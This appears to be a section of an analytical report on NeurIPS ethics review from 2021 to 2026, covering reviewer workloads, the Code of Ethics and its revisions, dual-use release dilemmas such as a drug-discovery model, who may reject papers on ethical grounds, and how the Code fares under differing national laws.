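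NeurIPS had 377 ethics reviewers for the 958 flagged papers in 2024. If each paper had received two reviews, as intended in 2021, the average load would have been slightly above the five papers that the organisers asked each reviewer to accept. NeurIPS (2025) listed 641 ethics reviewers for the following year but gave no count of flagged papers. Neither NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) nor its *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) gives one. No figures for 2026 appear to be public yet, and the conference is due to open in Sydney on December 6 (NeurIPS, 2026).

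Ethics reviews have also become harder to study. Liu and colleagues could read the ethics reviews of every accepted 2021 paper that had them. NeurIPS now makes an ethics review public only if it accepts the paper and the paper's authors choose to release the review, a rule described in its call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) and already in place in 2024. Anyone repeating the 2021 analysis under this rule would see only the reviews that authors chose to release.

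## The Code of Ethics and the changing guidelines

In 2020 the ethics reviewers worked from guidelines that authors could not see. The NeurIPS board gave the 2021 general chair, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, a mandate to form a committee and draft public guidelines. NeurIPS has revised its guidelines several times since, and in 2023 it adopted a Code of Ethics.

### The first public guidelines

According to Bengio and colleagues, the committee included the AI ethics researchers Kate Crawford, Iason Gabriel and Deborah Raji, the legal scholars Jeanne Fromer and Amanda Levendowski, and the machine learning researchers Alina Beygelzimer and Samy Bengio. The committee started from the guidelines that ethics reviewers had used the year before. The program chairs promised to publish the criteria before the submission deadline.

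The 2021 guidelines had two parts. The first prompted authors to think about foreseeable harm to society, and the second covered research practice, such as how they obtained personal data. TMLR, a machine learning journal, adapted the text for its own authors. Its version consists largely of questions, such as whether a method could become part of a weapon, deceive people or threaten their livelihoods. TMLR warns that there is not always a "bright line between ethical and unethical research", so it mainly expects authors to be open about the issues.

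TMLR's version also gives practical advice. Authors who present a new attack on machine learning systems should offer defences, as computer security researchers do. If a harmful application is incidental to a method, they should replace it with a harmless one, such as classifying birds instead of people's ethnicity. The hardest papers are those whose main contribution is questionable, like a method for reconstructing someone's face from their speech. For these, the only advice is to examine whether the merits outweigh the harms. NeurIPS kept this passage almost word for word in 2023.

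In 2022, NeurIPS added the list of deprecated datasets and a warning about what Luccioni and colleagues call misuse of algorithms "to produce contradictory results". They seem to have meant using a model for the opposite of its purpose, since the 2023 guidelines give the example of drug-discovery methods that can help design biochemical weapons.

NeurIPS also released a first draft of a code of ethics that year, to give the community more thorough guidance. Luccioni and colleagues reported that the existing guidelines were too general to settle several disputes, including whether researchers could download data from public repositories to train models.

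### What the Code requires

NeurIPS adopted the Code of Ethics in April 2023. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, Bengio, Luccioni and Raji argued that researchers could often minimise harm through practical improvements such as better documentation. They called the Code an initial version and promised to revise it as the field changed.

The Code has four main parts. One covers harm done during research to participants or to the people in a dataset, another covers harm to society, and a third proposes ways to reduce harm. The short final part covers where to report violations and reserves the conference's right to reject papers. Some provisions are worded much more strongly than others.

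| Strength | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Firm rules | Pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum hourly rate. Follow the institution's process for research on people. Respect dataset licences. Do not submit research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Do not circulate work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. |
| Expectations | Stop using withdrawn datasets, except to audit or criticise them. Ask people for consent to use their data, or explain why this was impossible. Do not use surveillance to predict protected categories. Protect against any security risks. |
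| Requests to reflect | Consider whether the work could injure people, discriminate against them or damage the environment. Communicate whether it could help with fraud, harassment or political impersonation. |

Most of the firm rules concern things that authors control and can document, such as what they paid their crowdworkers. It makes sense to be less strict about distant consequences, which depend on what other people do. But the two outright bans on harmful research are the hardest rules to apply. Authors describe their own primary goal, so someone improving a targeting system could present it as a general method for tracking objects. NeurIPS also does not define "facilitates", and much legitimate security research could help a criminal.

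The Code also left the dispute about public data largely unresolved. Authors must respect a licence if a dataset has one, but for other data NeurIPS notes only that norms on copyright and fair use are still evolving.

TMLR's version of the guidelines and the 2023 reviewer guidelines both cover research that could threaten people's economic security, for instance through automation, but the Code leaves this harm out. The omission matters more now that NeurIPS asks reviewers to flag potential violations of the Code, because they cannot flag this harm as a violation.

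The Code of Ethics is separate from the *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Code of Conduct*, which prohibits harassment, bullying and scientific misconduct such as fabrication and plagiarism. The Code of Conduct applies to everyone at the conference, including sponsors. Organisers can warn or expel offenders, bar them from future conferences or report them to their employers or the police. Anyone they punish can appeal, whereas the Code of Ethics has no appeals provision.

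The preamble to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics assigns reproducibility to the Code of Conduct, but the Code of Conduct does not mention it. The provision on reproducibility is in the Code of Ethics itself.

### Changes to the reviewer guidance

NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* treated the new Code as a minimal standard and added more detailed questions. It also gave reviewers a framework of principles, including that AI should be "governable", which includes being able to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. This principle suits a company running a product better than it suits most NeurIPS authors, who publish a method and don't deploy a system.

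That year NeurIPS also let reviewers flag a paper for failing to comply with the Code. This option overlapped with nearly every other area on the form, so selecting it did not specify what was wrong with the paper.

NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* listed eight areas of risk. Three concerned the research itself: studies on people; the handling of privacy, consent and copyright; and whether the data was good enough and represented the right population. The other five were possible harms from the work: threats to safety or security, unfair bias, deception or harassment, environmental damage, and human rights violations, including through surveillance.

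These areas follow the Code's headings much more closely than the 2021 list did, so the rule behind a flag is easier to find. They no longer include research integrity, the area that had attracted misplaced plagiarism complaints.

NeurIPS also defined the job of ethics reviewers more precisely in 2024. A flag was now a claim that an ethical concern existed, and ethics reviewers had to "validate or disprove" it. They could raise other concerns and suggest remedies, but a paper did not need to resolve a risk completely. NeurIPS also told them that finding no problem was acceptable, which was useful advice because many flagged papers had turned out to have none.

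Little changed in 2025. NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) told technical reviewers to flag papers with "ethical issues", the same instruction as in 2022. NeurIPS's *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2025) made area chairs responsible for making sure reviewers flagged questionable papers.

The 2026 rules are much stricter about when reviewers should flag a paper. In its main track handbook, NeurIPS asks reviewers to flag only significant concerns that need an expert, and the form labels each of the eight areas a "major concern". Reviewers who see an obvious violation, such as a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, should take it to the area chair instead. In the datasets track, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to request an ethics review only if they are not confident enough to judge the problem or suggest a remedy themselves. One example is a dataset for testing child-safety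 guardrails that seems to lack proper access controls.

This should save ethics reviewers from many pointless referrals. But it relies on technical reviewers to know when a problem is beyond their expertise, and they have a poor record of spotting problems at all.

The handbook also reprints the Code and adds new enforcement powers. NeurIPS can investigate a paper at any time, even after publication, and can revoke its published status, inform the authors' institutions or impose sanctions at future conferences. The drafting looks hasty, because the penalties include informing the institutions of "the colluding parties", a phrase that belongs to the handbook's rules on reviewers and authors who collude.

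### Dual-use work and openness

Dual-use research can be used for beneficial or harmful ends. Under the Code, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with the necessary safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. Authors who expose a security flaw in a system should follow the owner's procedures for responsible disclosure, which usually involve reporting the flaw privately and allowing time for a fix.

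The disclosure rule works well when the owner can repair the system. It helps less with a model that people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot fix their copies. NeurIPS also gives no advice on what to do when the owner has no disclosure procedure or ignores the report.

In the same part of the Code, NeurIPS expects authors to provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. When they release a model or other artifact, they should also make available what outsiders need to examine it, such as code, weights and training settings. For most papers this openness doesn't conflict with safety, but it does when the details needed to check a result are also the ones needed to cause harm. Even if authors keep the weights private, a full account of the data and method may let a competent group rebuild the model.

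The Code does not establish which demand takes priority. It leaves authors some room, since the information for reproducing results "can include" code, data or weights but need not include all of them. The datasets track is stricter. If the main contribution is reusable software, authors must release the code when they submit the paper, and reviewers must be able to access a new dataset without asking the researchers personally. NeurIPS allows restricted access in rare cases for ethical or public-interest reasons, if there is an established and efficient process for granting it.

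The drug-discovery example shows how hard these choices can be. A chemist might train a model to propose molecules that treat a disease and aren't toxic. Someone else could reverse the second goal and use the model to search for poisons.

If the chemist submitted this model to NeurIPS, the ban on weapons research would not apply, because the primary goal is medical. The ban on facilitating illegal activity would apply only if read so broadly that it also excluded a lot of ordinary chemistry. The chemist would have to consider foreseeable misuse and be open about it, which would take a paragraph. Replacing the application with a harmless one would defeat the purpose of the paper, and there is no system owner to notify.

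The chemist's difficult decision is what to release. The model arguably has a high risk of misuse, so the chemist should restrict access and might withhold the part that predicts toxicity. But that part helps make the proposed drugs safe, and other researchers could not properly check the results without it. The Code can be used to justify either publishing or withholding it. Its instruction to weigh merits against harms is the closest it comes to a test, but a machine learning reviewer with no knowledge of toxicology would struggle to apply it.

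NeurIPS would probably accept the paper with a discussion of misuse and whatever access conditions the chemist had chosen. That seems right for a model with real medical value, although a code of conduct will not deter anyone looking for a poison. A paper written to demonstrate the danger would be harder to handle. Its goal would be protective, but publishing its list of toxic molecules would be dangerous, and without the list readers would have to take the main result partly on trust.

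### Who can reject a paper

NeurIPS has never let ethics reviewers reject papers themselves. Its documents disagree about who can.

| Document | Who may reject a paper on ethical grounds |
|---|---|
| 2021 announcement by Beygelzimer and colleagues | Program chairs, in extreme cases |
| 2022 retrospective by Luccioni and colleagues | Track chairs, for datasets papers |
| 2023 call for papers (NeurIPS) | Program chairs, in extreme cases |
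| 2023 reviewer guidelines (NeurIPS) | Area chairs exclusively, on ethics reviewers' recommendations |
| 2024 call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS) | Program committee, for gross violations |
| 2026 main track handbook (NeurIPS) | Program chairs, in extreme cases |
| 2026 call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS) | Program committee, for gross violations |

The two 2023 documents contradict each other, although some of their apparent differences arise only because the program committee includes both area chairs and program chairs. The program chairs probably made the final decisions, as they did in 2021.

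The organisers have been much more consistent about the purpose of ethics review. The 2021 chairs called it educational, and Luccioni and colleagues wrote that they had not designed it to be "punitive or exclusionary". NeurIPS has described it in similar terms in every explanation it has published for its calls for ethics reviewers from 2023 to 2026.

This left some people unsure whether ethical issues alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper, and the question came up on OpenReview in 2022. The 2021 program chairs had already made clear that this was possible, but Luccioni and colleagues did not answer the question in their retrospective. They proposed discussing it at an open meeting during the conference.

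In their call for reviewers the following year, the ethics review chairs confirmed that the program committee could reject a paper for grossly violating the Code, but stressed that this was rare (NeurIPS, 2023). In 2022, the committee had rejected two of 10,858 submissions on ethical grounds because their authors could not fix the problems in time for publication, and had invited them to revise and resubmit.

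NeurIPS can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but an author still cannot tell what counts as a gross violation. The rejections in 2021 and 2022 depended on how quickly the authors could fix the paper, which reflects the conference schedule as well as how serious the problem is. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* is somewhat clearer. It defines a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm outside the field's current norms, and asks reviewers to describe each issue in terms of the ACL's code.

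Ethical concerns can also lead to a NeurIPS paper's rejection through its review scores, without a formal rejection on ethical grounds. In 2020, reviewers had to keep ethical concerns out of the overall score. By 2022, NeurIPS listed "unaddressed ethical considerations" as an example of a reason for the lowest possible score, and the 2025 and 2026 scales do the same. Rejection statistics will not distinguish papers rejected this way from other rejected papers.

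The 2026 handbook makes the educational description harder to accept. It tells reviewers that requesting an ethics review means a paper has concerns that "would constitute rejection if they are substantiated". It also lets them decide whether a paper that fails to discuss dual-use implications should be revised, or rejected with encouragement to submit elsewhere. Yet it still advises them that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a ground for rejection, so an author who reads the handbook could reasonably expect either outcome.

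### One code for many legal systems

NeurIPS acknowledged in its 2023 reviewer guidelines that there are no global ethical principles or laws, and described the Code as a baseline. In 2022, for example, several papers raised questions about institutional review boards (IRBs), but the chairs did not require authors to use one because access varies so much between countries.

Under the Code of Ethics, authors must follow their institution's process for research on people if it has one. Otherwise, they can arrange an equivalent informal review, for instance by their peers. Under the 2023 guidelines, authors should explain how they protected participants. A strict requirement for institutional review board (IRB) approval would have excluded researchers at institutions without a board, but informal review gives participants less independent protection.

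Having an IRB is not always enough either. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) compares the NeurIPS rule with that of USENIX Security, a computer security conference. USENIX encourages authors to consult an IRB if they have one, but warns that its approval is not sufficient, because IRBs are not expected to understand computer security well. IRBs may not understand machine learning well either, but the Code contains no such warning.

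Several of the Code's other rules depend on local law, including those on wages and bulk surveillance data. For copyright, the test in the 2023 guidelines is whether authors have complied with the law of their own country. Two groups in different countries could therefore collect the same data in the same way, and only one might be breaking the rules. Reviewers cannot see who the authors are, so they may not know which country's law to apply. Authors cannot always tell them, because they are expected to preserve their anonymity when they mention special considerations due to local laws, according to the NeurIPS checklist reproduced in *ARA* (2026), a paper on automated reproducibility assessment.

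The ban on work that facilitates illegal activity raises a more serious problem, because some laws are abusive. A government might outlaw research on evading censorship, for example. NeurIPS allows for this by asking authors for additional information when human rights violations prevented them from obeying the law. Without that exception, the Code could help repressive governments suppress research. But if an author explains in the checklist why they broke such a law and NeurIPS accepts the paper, it will publish the explanation under their name.

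Since 2024, NeurIPS has also asked ethics reviewers to consider whether a concern depends on cultural context and "may not be a worldwide issue". This sensibly discourages reviewers from imposing their own country's norms, but it could also excuse practices that a government has made normal, such as monitoring a minority. The Code's rule on surveillance partly guards against this. The original version referred only to "protected categories", which vary with each country's laws. The 2026 version names gender, race and sexuality, so for those characteristics the rule no longer depends on where the authors live.
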